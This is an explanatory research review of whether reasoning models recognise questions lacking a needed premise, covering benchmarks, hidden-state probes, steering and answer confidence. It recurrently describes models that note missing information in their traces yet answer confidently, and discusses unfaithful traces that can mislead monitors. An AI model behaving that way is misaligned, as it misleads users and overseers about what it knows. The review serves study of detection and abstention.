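# Do reasoning traces reveal when a model knows a question is underdetermined?

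## Underdetermined questions and where a model's recognition can show

A question is underdetermined when the information given does not fix exactly one valid answer. People ask such questions every day, mostly without noticing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who reports a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't state its weight. A vet's assistant would ask for the weight. A language model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, may also ask, or it may name a dose without knowing the weight.

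Before its final answer, a reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens. Reasoning models often write in the trace that something is missing and then answer anyway. People can read the trace, so they may take it as a record of what the model noticed. How far that is justified depends on what counts as missing information and on where one looks for signs that the model recognised it.

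### Counting the valid answers

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a school maths problem that this report will use throughout. James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, at 60 metres a sprint. How many metres does he run in a week? The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540.

Their definition counts answers. Let P be the set of premises and Q the question, and let F(P,Q) be the set of answers that follow logically from P and resolve Q. The question is answerable when F(P,Q) has exactly one member, which for James is 540. Now take away one premise and call the remaining set P′. The result is a missing-premise problem if and only if

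|F(P,Q)| = 1 and |F(P′,Q)| ≠ 1,

where the bars stand for the number of members. Without the 60 metres, James's total is 9s for any sprint length s: 540 if s is 60, 900 if s is 100. Whether that makes no answers or infinitely many is a matter of reading. No particular number follows from the remaining premises, so by the letter of the definition the set is empty; if one counts the numbers that the premises leave possible, it has a member for every length. The test comes out the same, since all that matters is whether the count is one. A deletion that leaves the count at one (the colour of James's shoes, say) removes a sentence but no missing premise.

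The formula 9s is a harder case because it does follow from the remaining information. If a formula counts as an answer, the set has one member again and nothing is missing. James's question asks for a number of metres, so the formula doesn't answer it. But that is a decision about how to read the question, and researchers who score models' replies have disagreed about whether to accept a formula.

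Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, arrive at the same idea through problem solving. They treat a problem as a set of variables, some with values, linked by constraints. A variable is *known* if the problem states its value or if one can derive it from the stated values and the constraints. James's problem has the constraint total = sprints × sessions × length. Without the length, only two of the three factors are known, so the total is unknown and the problem is underspecified. One more value would settle it. Li and colleagues include only problems that a single well-chosen question to the user can settle, so they can mark a model's choice of question right or wrong.

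### What can be missing

In the sprint problem the gap is in the question itself, but it can also be in a passage that the user supplies. For example, a user might paste in James's training diary and ask for his total weekly distance, when the diary lists the sessions but no distances. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, cover this case by applying the same count to a question together with its context. The question is answerable if exactly one answer is supported and underspecified otherwise. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) points out that a model may also fail because it cannot use a context that does contain the answer. The two failures look similar from outside, but the question is underdetermined only when the context lacks the answer.

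A question's intent can be unclear even when it gives every number needed. The answer to "James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres 3 times a week. How far does he run?" could be 180 metres a session or 540 metres a week. Li and colleagues call this semantic ambiguity and distinguish it from underspecification, because the ambiguity arises when the reader turns the words into a problem, and each reading then has its own answer. The question is still underdetermined in the sense that it has more than one valid answer.

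Questions with false premises differ from underdetermined questions, which lack information needed for an answer. Asking how fast winged leopards fly, for example, assumes something untrue. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) isolates this difference by adding an unsupported premise to school word problems. In one version the premise supplies a usable quantity (a price at which Wendi sells each item), and in the other it supplies a useless detail (Wendi's birthplace). Anyone who accepts the stated price can complete the calculation, and accepting what a speaker takes for granted is ordinary cooperative behaviour. To object, a model has to check whether the premise is supported, because checking whether there is enough information to calculate an answer will not reveal the problem.

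There are also questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens live. Kirichenko and colleagues separate these from underspecified questions because further details from the user would not help. Their benchmark also includes matters of opinion and questions whose answers may have changed since the model's training.

The central cases are questions that lack necessary information, supplied passages that lack it, and requests whose intent is unclear. In each case, the gap is in what the model received, and someone could close it with a specific clarification. An evaluator can therefore state what the model should have noticed and check whether the trace mentions it. With a false premise or an unsolved problem, a model may fail to object because it lacks a fact about the world, so that failure is weak evidence of how it handles gaps it has recognised.

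A hard question is different because it has exactly one valid answer, which the model may fail to find. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, sorts questions into three states: answerable and answered correctly, answerable and answered wrongly, and unanswerable. A model that gives 450 metres for James's complete problem has made an error that more careful work could fix, but no amount of work will produce the sprint length when the problem omits it. Wagner criticises the common practice of using a single number, the model's answer confidence (the probability it assigns to the words of its own answer), to catch both wrong answers and unanswerable questions.

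### Four places to look

A model's recognition that a question is underdetermined can show in its hidden states, its replies to direct questions, its reasoning trace and its final answer, and saying that the model "knows" means something different in each case.

A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer (stage of its calculation). People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the question was answerable. They fit it to stored hidden states from many questions, some answerable and some not. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total means the probe classifies the question as underdetermined. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which is now standard and has well-documented limits.

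The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, which *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains as the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At 0.8, the probe would rank a random problem with missing information, such as James's problem without the length, above a random complete problem about four times in five. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not depend on the cutoff score between "missing" and "complete".

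Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, turn this into a definition. A model *knows* a property, at a given layer, to the degree that a linear observer can predict the property from the hidden state, and it *expresses* the property to the degree that one can predict it from the answer. Knowing in this sense doesn't imply awareness. It is also a weak sense of knowing, because probing measures whether information is available in a representation, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses, and doesn't show whether the model uses it. The probe's labels also come from outside the model. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, train their "knowledge" probe on whether each problem is actually solvable, and they describe that label as a proxy for what the model knows.

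*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of questions about cause and effect, uses a stricter test. It accepts that a hidden state encodes an answer only if the readout recovers that answer, flips when a minimal edit to the question reverses the right answer, and beats control readouts that should find nothing. The second condition is the most valuable because a readout that had learned only the question's wording would be unlikely to flip.

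A direct question is a separate prompt that asks the model whether a problem can be answered, rather than asking for the answer. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, gave human participants the same task, having them first choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" and then write out either the solution or what was missing. A correct verdict from a model is stronger evidence than a probe's score in that the model itself produced it. But the prompt has already suggested that something might be missing, so a correct verdict shows that the model can judge answerability when asked, which it may or may not do while solving a problem.

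The trace comes closer to that. Detection means an explicit statement in the trace that needed information is missing or ambiguous, for example that the problem doesn't include the length of a sprint. The model makes this statement unprompted and can name the exact gap. But a trace can be low in faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what determined the answer. A model can write a doubt that doesn't influence what follows, and information can shape an answer without appearing in the trace. This matters for any monitor, a system that reads a model's trace or hidden states and flags or changes its behaviour.

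*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five responses to a missing premise. If the problem about James omits the sprint length, a model can give a number without comment; state an assumption ("taking 100-metre sprints, 900 metres"); say that information is missing and stop; give the conditional answer 9s, where s is the sprint length; or ask how long the sprints are. An abstention is a final answer that does not commit, because it says information is missing, asks for it, or says "I don't know". Stating an assumption does not count, because the model still gives a definite number.

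Studies differ on whether a conditional answer counts as recognition. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, score a variable expression as recognition because they take it as a sign that the model has spotted the unknown. For two of their question sets, Fan and colleagues instructed their automatic judge to count a formula with variables as answering. The reply "9s" would pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so abstention rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

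The final answer matters most to a user, but it can be misleading evidence of whether the model recognised that a question was underdetermined. A model that declines every question abstains on all the underdetermined ones without recognising any of them, while another may confidently answer "540 metres" even though its trace mentions the missing information. Gu and colleagues therefore measure detection and abstention separately and call the shortfall between them the detection-to-abstention gap.

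Training gives one reason to expect such a shortfall. Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. With a verifiable reward, the model is rewarded when its final answer matches a known correct one. On James's complete problem, 540 earns the reward, while a wrong number and a request for clarification both earn nothing. The version without the length has no correct number to match, so this kind of training can't use it unless someone adds a rule that rewards abstaining. Gu and colleagues added a rule under which abstaining earns a point on an underspecified question and loses a point on a complete one.

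### How researchers make the test questions

Most test questions start as ordinary problems with known answers, and the simplest way to make them underdetermined is to delete something. Fan and colleagues took school problems with two or three numerical conditions, removed one at random, and had people discard any that were still solvable. That check is necessary because many sentences aren't needed to solve the problem. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) automates the check. Its procedure removes a random sentence that contains a digit, asks a language model whether the rest is solvable, and labels the sentence essential or redundant. Li and colleagues were more careful. Their annotators translated each problem into variables and equations. After a program confirmed that the equations gave the right answer, they withheld one needed value and rewrote the text without it.

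The amount of information deleted varies greatly. To make GSM8K-Abstain, one of the mathematical parts of AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues removed everything before the final question. James's problem would be reduced to the question of how many total metres he runs in a week, a gap much easier to notice than one missing number.

Another method swaps the question. Fan and colleagues shuffled the stories and questions of elementary problems, so that a story about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. A third method rewrites a condition. Sun and colleagues had editors produce unanswerable problems in five categories: vague information, such as "some emails" (49%), missing information (32%), unrealistic conditions, questions about an object that the story never mentions, and missing questions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song,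 2025) applied the same categories to competition problems, using OpenAI's o3-mini model to edit them. Two of the authors checked a sample by hand and judged about 87% of the edits correct. For the test set, they kept 246 problems that people had verified.

| Question set | Starting material | How the gap arises | Answerable counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiP-Formula (Fan and colleagues) | None | A rule generates 50 formulas with an undefined variable, such as ln(a + b) | No |
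| MiP-SVAMP (Fan and colleagues) | Elementary word problems | Story and question come from different problems (300 questions) | No |
| MiP-GSM8K, MiP-MATH (Fan and colleagues) | School and competition problems | One premise removed (582 and 58 questions) | The original problem |
| UMWP (Sun and colleagues) | Four sets of word problems | Human edits in five categories (2,600 questions) | 2,600 answerable questions from the same four sets |
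| SUM (Shi and colleagues) | Competition problems | o3-mini's edits in the same five categories | The original problem |
| GSM-Q, in QuestBench (Li and colleagues) | School problems with a distracting detail | One needed value withheld | The problem with the value restored |
| GSM8K-Abstain, in AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues) | School problems | All text before the final question removed | The original problem |

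The last column matters because the unanswerable items in many benchmarks have no answerable counterpart, as *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) notes. Wagner's example is SelfAware, a widely used set whose unanswerable questions tend to be philosophical and whose answerable ones are ordinary factual questions. A classifier that used only which words each question contained, with no language model involved, told the two kinds apart with an AUROC of 0.87. A probe that does well on such a set may therefore be detecting the type of question rather than whether it can be answered.

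Matched versions also help with the other measurements. They identify a model that abstains on everything, because it will abstain on the complete problem too. They also show whether the model could have solved the problem with nothing missing. Li and colleagues checked this by restoring the withheld value and looking only at the problems the model then got right. If a model cannot work out James's 540 metres from all three numbers, its failure to mention a missing one is hard to interpret.

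Even when the two versions of a problem match closely, the one with a premise removed is shorter. Villuri and colleagues, who study logical conclusions and not missing premises, could build some false conclusions from exactly the words of the true ones, but this is impossible when a premise is deleted. The redundant sentences that *Pause or Fabricate?* identifies suggest a partial remedy, because removing one of them also shortens the problem but still leaves it with exactly one answer.

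## What probes find in hidden states before the model writes anything

To find out whether a model's hidden states distinguish James's complete problem from the version without the sprint length, a researcher needs many complete and incomplete questions and a rule that correctly sorts new ones by their hidden states. Comparing James's two versions isn't enough, because any two different texts produce different hidden states.

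### Training and testing a probe

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure. The researchers give a model each question and, before it writes a reply, store the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer. A language model computes each token's hidden state from that token and the ones before it, so the last token's is the first that can reflect the whole question.

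They then pick one layer. Call the hidden state there h. They rescale each of its numbers using that number's mean m and standard deviation s over the training questions, which gives z = (h − m)/s. The probe is a logistic regression on the rescaled numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here w·z is the probe's weighted sum of those numbers, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the question is underdetermined. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. With y = 1 for an underdetermined training question and y = 0 for an answerable one, training looks for the weights that make this quantity smallest:

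−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum grows whenever the probe gives a low probability to the right label. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty matters because the probe has more weights than training questions. Hidden states in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, contain 2,560 numbers, each with its own weight, while Kamiński and colleagues had about 600 questions per dataset. A probe with this many weights can nearly always fit its training labels, even random ones, so only its score on held-out questions is informative. They therefore divided each dataset into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. They chose λ using only the training parts.

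### A signal that the answers did not show

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) started this line of work with reading comprehension in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. Each question came with a passage, which lacked the answer if the question was unanswerable. The researchers used three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 has questions people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Natural Questions has real Google queries, and the researchers paired some of these with a similar paragraph that did not answer them. MuSiQue has questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and for the unanswerable ones the researchers replaced at least one needed paragraph with a similar but unhelpful one.

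For each dataset, they ran three models, with 11 to 30 billion parameters, on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable training questions. They took the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token and trained a logistic regression probe on it to flag unanswerable questions. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that were unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that were flagged. The probes scored between 75.5 and 90.4 out of 100.

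The models' own replies did far worse, scoring between 5.7 and 46.3 with every refusal to answer counted as a flag. The probes can't simply have picked up the reply the model was about to give, since it was so often an invented answer. Adding an instruction to the prompt about what to do if the question had no answer raised the replies' scores to between 54.1 and 92.3, but eight of the nine probe scores moved by about one point or less. The instruction seems mainly to have changed what the models did with information already in their hidden states.

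Slobodkin and colleagues found a second trace of this information in high-probability replies that ranked below the top one. Beam search generates text by keeping several high-probability candidate replies and outputting the top one. The researchers checked the other candidates and, if any acknowledged that the question was unanswerable, replaced the top reply with "unanswerable". For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, with three candidates, this raised F1 from 50.1 to 65.4. Accuracy on answerable questions stayed at 87.1%, so such acknowledgements did not appear among the candidates for every question.

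Their plots of the hidden states suggest that the signal varies in strength. Unanswerable questions that a model wrongly answered lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it declined. The hidden state was less clear when the model answered, so it is a little too simple to say that the model knew and answered anyway.

As a baseline, Slobodkin and colleagues trained the same classifier on the model's first layer, where a token's numbers don't yet reflect its context, and got scores between 15 and 48. These scores show that the first generated token alone didn't reveal the label. The baseline doesn't test whether the question's wording did, because the first layer at that token's position contains no information about the question.

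### Carrying a probe to other questions

If a probe has found something general about missing information, it should work on questions unlike those it learned from. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tried a simpler kind of probe. They averaged the hidden states of unanswerable questions, averaged those of answerable questions, and subtracted:

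v = mean(h, unanswerable) − mean(h, answerable)

The vector v runs from the centre of one group of hidden states to the centre of the other. A new question's score is how far its hidden state h lies along v, h·v/‖v‖, and a cutoff on the score classifies the question. This method does not adjust thousands of weights to fit the training labels.

Lavi and colleagues looked for a direction in hidden states that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. They computed one at each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, using the few formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply. On held-out questions from the dataset used to compute it, the direction caught 82 to 84% of unanswerable questions, while a trained logistic regression caught 86 to 87%. On other datasets, the share caught by the regression fell by 30.2% on average, compared with 7.4% for the direction, apparently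 because the regression had learned more patterns specific to its training set. On MuSiQue, however, the regression had the higher F1.

Much of the direction's remaining drop in performance came from the cutoff. The direction still ranked questions in roughly the right order, but the best cutoff differed between datasets. Resetting it brought average performance to within 2.6% of that of directions derived from the test dataset itself. Some of the errors also came from the datasets' labels, which were wrong for 26 of the 100 misclassified questions that Lavi and colleagues checked by hand.

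In other tests, probes transferred less consistently. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes on SQuAD with the model Gemma 2 and reached 85 to 90% accuracy there. At a late layer, the probes also did well on small equation problems, such as finding n × t when the problem defines n but not t, which is similar to James's problem without the sprint length. At an earlier layer, they did considerably worse on the same equations and failed on questions about the ages of celebrities, where the answer depends on whether the model has heard of the person.

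Kamiński and colleagues ran the widest comparison, using six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters and six datasets. The datasets cover three reasons why a question can lack an answer, with two datasets for each. SUM, from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, and UMWP, from Sun and colleagues, contain flawed mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue contain questions paired with passages that lack the answer. SelfAware and KUQ contain "known unknowns", questions that nobody can answer. Kamiński and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another.

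| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | Held-out questions from that dataset | 0.94 to 0.98 (each model's average) |
| SUM or UMWP | The other mathematics set | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 or MuSiQue | The other passage set | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Mathematics or SQuAD 2.0 | The other kind | 0.66 to 0.94, or 0.38 to 0.94 with another choice of layer |
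| SelfAware | SUM | 0.46 to 0.57 |

Transfer between the two mathematics datasets matters most for James's problem, and the results are encouraging. A probe trained on SUM's competition problems can rank UMWP's school problems by whether they have an answer, and a probe trained on UMWP can do the same for SUM. The datasets differ in difficulty, and o3-mini edited SUM while people edited UMWP, so a quirk of one editor's style can't explain the transfer. The method also works on at least one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.87 on SUM and 0.95 on UMWP.

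How well probes transfer between mathematics and passages depends heavily on the layer. Kamiński and colleagues used the layer with the best average score within datasets. When they added two datasets to that average, the best layer changed in three of the six models and some transfer scores fell below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to rate answerable questions as more likely to lack information than unanswerable ones. Depending on the layer, someone who reports only one could conclude either that models have one general signal for missing information or that they have several unrelated ones.

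Conversations are harder still. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece, as if James gave the number of sprints in one message and their length two messages later. Probes trained on single questions should have flagged every turn before the last necessary piece arrived. At the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, they scored only 0.20 to 0.55 in three of the four models tested. New probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93. So the hidden states did contain information about whether the user had said enough, but in a form that the single-question probes missed.

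### What the wording gives away

The probe scored 0.93, but a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages, with no access to the model, scored 0.91 on the same conversations. Such a baseline is an ordinary classifier trained on how often each word occurs in a text, with more weight for words that are rare in the dataset as a whole (a scheme known as TF-IDF). If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success may be due to vocabulary.

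The word-frequency baseline scored 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ. In both sets, the answerable questions come from existing factual collections and the unanswerable ones (such as "Did we invent math or discover it?") were written separately, so the two kinds of question also differ in genre. A baseline trained on either set scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other, so agreement between the sets is not evidence of a signal deeper than word frequency. The probes' score of about 0.995 within SelfAware, the highest in the study, is therefore probably the least informative.

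SUM and MuSiQue consist of minimal pairs, in which each question has a near twin with the opposite label. The two versions of James's problem, for example, share almost every word, so vocabulary barely helps to tell which is complete. The baseline scored 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue, where chance is 0.5. The SUM score is probably so far below chance because a test question's twin was often in the training set, which led the baseline to associate their shared words with the wrong label. The probes used data with the same twins and still beat the baseline by 0.44 to 0.72 across the mathematics and passage sets.

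Minimal pairs don't remove every surface cue. Besides the difference in length noted earlier, a probe could detect that a numeral is missing even if the hidden states don't encode that the numeral was needed.

Wagner shows how much a probe's score can drop when both kinds of question come from the same source. Hidden-state probes reached 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware. On CREPE, a set of real questions from one Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption, similar probes reached only 0.69 to 0.73. The word baseline also fell, from 0.87 to 0.59. False assumptions are a different problem from missing premises and may be harder to detect, so the drop can't all be attributed to wording. Still, Wagner concludes that most of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware is specific to that benchmark, though a moderate signal carries over.

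Wording can also hide a shared signal. Kamiński and colleagues subtracted the part of each hidden state that they could predict from word frequencies, then retrained the probes. Within SelfAware, the scores fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, so the hidden states contained a signal besides vocabulary. Transfer from SelfAware to SUM, which had been near chance in all six models, rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of them. In those models, the original probe had apparently relied on genre cues that were useless for mathematics. Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether models represent "nobody knows this" separately from "this problem lacks a number", which is right because the six models were evenly split.

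To check for mistakes in the procedure, Kamiński and colleagues also shuffled the labels at random and repeated the training. A sound procedure should then score about 0.5 on held-out questions, because there is no real pattern to find, and theirs scored 0.47 to 0.52. This control would have revealed whether test questions had leaked into training or the probe's many weights had produced good scores from noise. It can't reveal whether the probe relies on vocabulary cues, because shuffling also breaks the link between words and labels.

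*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, a stricter test for memorisation. These tasks give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. If the probe does nearly as well on these labels as on the real property, its success on the real property is weak evidence that the hidden states encode it.

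### Whether the model uses the signal

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that information is present in the hidden states, and the model may not use it. For example, a hidden state might encode how many numerals James's problem contains even if the count doesn't affect the reply.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover a property the network never learned. The experiment passed the coordinates of points in a square through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, as well as it did from a network trained for the purpose. With enough random functions of an input, some weighted combination of them will approximate nearly any smooth property of that input.

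It is debatable how far this objection applies to missing premises. The position of a point is a simple, smooth property, and so, loosely, is the genre of a question, which can be predicted from word frequencies alone. Whether a word problem determines its answer depends on how its sentences fit together, and changing one phrase can reverse this property. A probe trained on only a few hundred questions seems less likely to recover it from random functions of the text. The objection therefore weighs more against SelfAware scores than against SUM scores. Kutluozen and colleagues also propose testing a probe under conditions that differ from its training, as the transfer tests between datasets do.

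In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses, though for a different property, truth. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give false answers about whether factual statements were true, and used a truth probe that other researchers had validated. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, they listed the features the probe weighted most and those that most affected the model's output. Only 12 of the top 100 features on each list appeared on both. Removing features common to the two lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that removing the probe-only features flipped no answers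 in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. A probe's success therefore doesn't show how much of the information it uses is also used by the model.

Testing whether a model uses this information requires changing its hidden states and observing its behaviour. Slobodkin and colleagues computed the smallest change that would prevent any linear classifier from telling answerable from unanswerable questions, and applied it to Flan-UL2's hidden states as it began its reply to SQuAD questions. F1 for recognising unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, and from 65.4 to 32.7 when they also searched the lower-ranked candidates, which suggests that the model had been using the erased information. The edit also reduced accuracy on answerable questions, but by much less, from 87.1% to 82.0%.

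Lavi and colleagues shifted hidden states along a direction they had chosen to represent unanswerability. Shifting them towards "unanswerable" made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, and shifting them the other way cut this to 19.4%. The direction therefore affects behaviour, but part of that effect follows from how they chose it. From all the layers and positions, they kept the direction that most raised the probability of the first token of "unanswerable", in a prompt that had told the model to use this word. Shifting towards abstention worked almost as well on answerable questions, of which the models then declined 95.2%. A direction that represented only replying "unanswerable" would have the same effect.

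*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a signal of ambiguity is concentrated in very few of the hidden state's numbers, sometimes in just one. Probes on hidden states averaged over the whole prompt separated ambiguous from clear questions with 91 to 97% accuracy in three models. Changing only those few numbers made the models abstain more often on ambiguous questions. The signal appeared in early layers, which could mean that models recognise ambiguity early. The probes could also be detecting a shallow cue, since a clear question often contains a date or a place that the ambiguous one lacks.

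*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports the most recent and best-controlled experiment of this type. The researchers wrote pairs of questions that differ in a single detail. For example, asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" makes it clear which one is meant. From 64 such pairs, they computed the same kind of direction as Lavi and colleagues, using the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They then used it to steer Qwen3-4B in the mode where it writes a reasoning trace before answering.

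At some middle layers, adding the arrow made the model abstain on more of the ambiguous test questions, and subtracting it made the model abstain on fewer. Random arrows had no effect, so disturbing the hidden state isn't enough to cause the change. Arrows computed from questions in separate datasets had weaker effects. That fits the concern about wording, because such an arrow partly reflects differences between the datasets, which have no bearing on whether to abstain.

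Itai and colleagues also computed arrows for questions about invented novels and for harmful requests, and found that each arrow changed abstention on the other kinds of question. The arrows share a component, so some of what they capture must be a general tendency not to answer, whether the model is given a question with two readings or a request for help picking a lock. That shared component needn't represent missing information.

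These experiments are strong evidence that, in several models, hidden-state differences between answerable and unanswerable questions affect whether the model abstains. It is less clear what the signal represents, which may be closer to "don't answer this" than to "the sprint length is missing". The experiments also cover passages and short factual questions better than mathematics. Kamiński and colleagues, who have the strongest transfer results for mathematics, state that they make claims only about decoding and did not test whether their directions cause abstention. For James's problem, there is good evidence that a probe can detect the missing information, but only indirect evidence that the model acts on what the probe detects.

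Another weakness of strongly pushing the hidden state along a direction is that it shows what the model does when the signal is much larger than usual. Erasure tests whether the model depends on the signal at its ordinary strength, so the erasure result is better evidence about ordinary use, though it comes from one model and one dataset.

### Why the reading comes before the trace

Once a reasoning model has written that the sprint length is missing, its later hidden states will reflect that sentence, much as they reflect the prompt. A probe applied then might detect only what anyone could read in the trace. This complicates results such as those in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where probes became more accurate as the trace went on.

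Probing the hidden state at the last prompt token avoids the difficulty because the model hasn't written any of the trace yet. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so nothing the model writes later can change it. If the probe already separates the two versions of James's problem at that token, the information came from processing the problem, not from a doubt that appears 500 tokens later.

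The prompt may still affect what probes find, because a model may process a question differently after a warning that it might be unanswerable. Lavi and colleagues gave the model this warning, as did Slobodkin and colleagues in some of their runs. Slobodkin and colleagues compared results with and without the warning and found that the probes worked almost as well without it, but they tested three older models that did not write reasoning traces.

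Reading hidden states this early can also miss some gaps. *Dr. No* (2026) steered a small model with features read at the point where the model was about to answer. This worked well for mathematics problems whose flaw is visible in the text and poorly for MuSiQue, where the gap appears only once the model has combined several facts. The paper's explanation is that the hidden state at that point captures what is unanswerable in the prompt as written, and that some gaps emerge during the reasoning. Slobodkin and colleagues' probes were also weakest on MuSiQue, although they still scored above 75.

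James's problem requires only a series of multiplications, and the missing length is obvious from the start. In a longer problem, the length might not matter until the sixth step, for example, to calculate how much water James should drink. A low probe score at the end of such a prompt would be weak evidence that the model will fail to detect the gap, because it may still do so while writing the trace.

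## What answer confidence, hedges and direct questions show

If a model answers James's incomplete problem with "540 metres", users see the reply but not the model's hidden states. They can also ask the model about the question or its confidence, and developers can often look up the answer confidence. Any of these signals could contain the information that probes find, and the best way to check is to compare the signals and probes on the same questions.

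### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions look alike

Wagner ran this comparison on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. Each gave short answers to up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware. The models got only 28 to 42% of the answerable questions right, so there were many examples of all three states: correct, wrong but answerable, and unanswerable.

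Wagner measured answer confidence with two numbers. One is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

c = (1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i, given everything before it. If the answer were two tokens, "540" and "metres", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, c would be about −0.08, close to its maximum of 0. The other number, entropy, is low when the model puts most of its probability on a single first token and high when it spreads that probability over many. Both measure how predictable the answer's words are. "540 metres" can be a predictable reply to a familiar kind of problem even if the problem doesn't determine the answer.

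Wagner trained the same kind of classifier on these two numbers and on the hidden state at the last prompt token. Answer confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84. It was worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for hidden states. The 0.54 came from the largest model.

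The averages for Gemma 2 2B show why a single threshold on answer confidence fails. On a standardised scale, answer confidence averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. A threshold of 0.3 would reject both the typical wrong answer and the typical unanswerable question, so the user would not learn whether to try a better model or supply the missing information. The hidden-state score averaged 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for wrong ones, but −0.90 for unanswerable questions.

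A stricter confidence threshold can block most unanswerable questions, but it also blocks many correct answers. Wagner allowed at most 15% of unanswerable questions to be answered and at most 50% of wrong answers to get through. Under these limits, a confidence threshold alone kept 5 of Llama-3.1-8B's 16 correct test answers. Adding a second threshold on the hidden-state score kept 12. A single learned score that combined both signals kept 13, so the benefit comes from using both signals and doesn't require separate thresholds. These figures are only a rough guide because there were just 16 correct answers.

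Wagner retrained the probe without any wrong answers, and it still grouped wrong answers with correct ones. This rules out the original training labels, which counted both as answerable, as the cause of the grouping. The difference in genre between SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions could still be the cause.

Answer confidence detects some unanswerable questions. In Wagner's test of Gemma 2 2B, confidence separated questions about invented countries from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, presumably because no particular answer is likely to follow an unknown name. James's problem has no unfamiliar names, so the missing sprint length seems less likely to lower confidence this way, though Wagner did not test missing numbers.

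### Asking the model about itself

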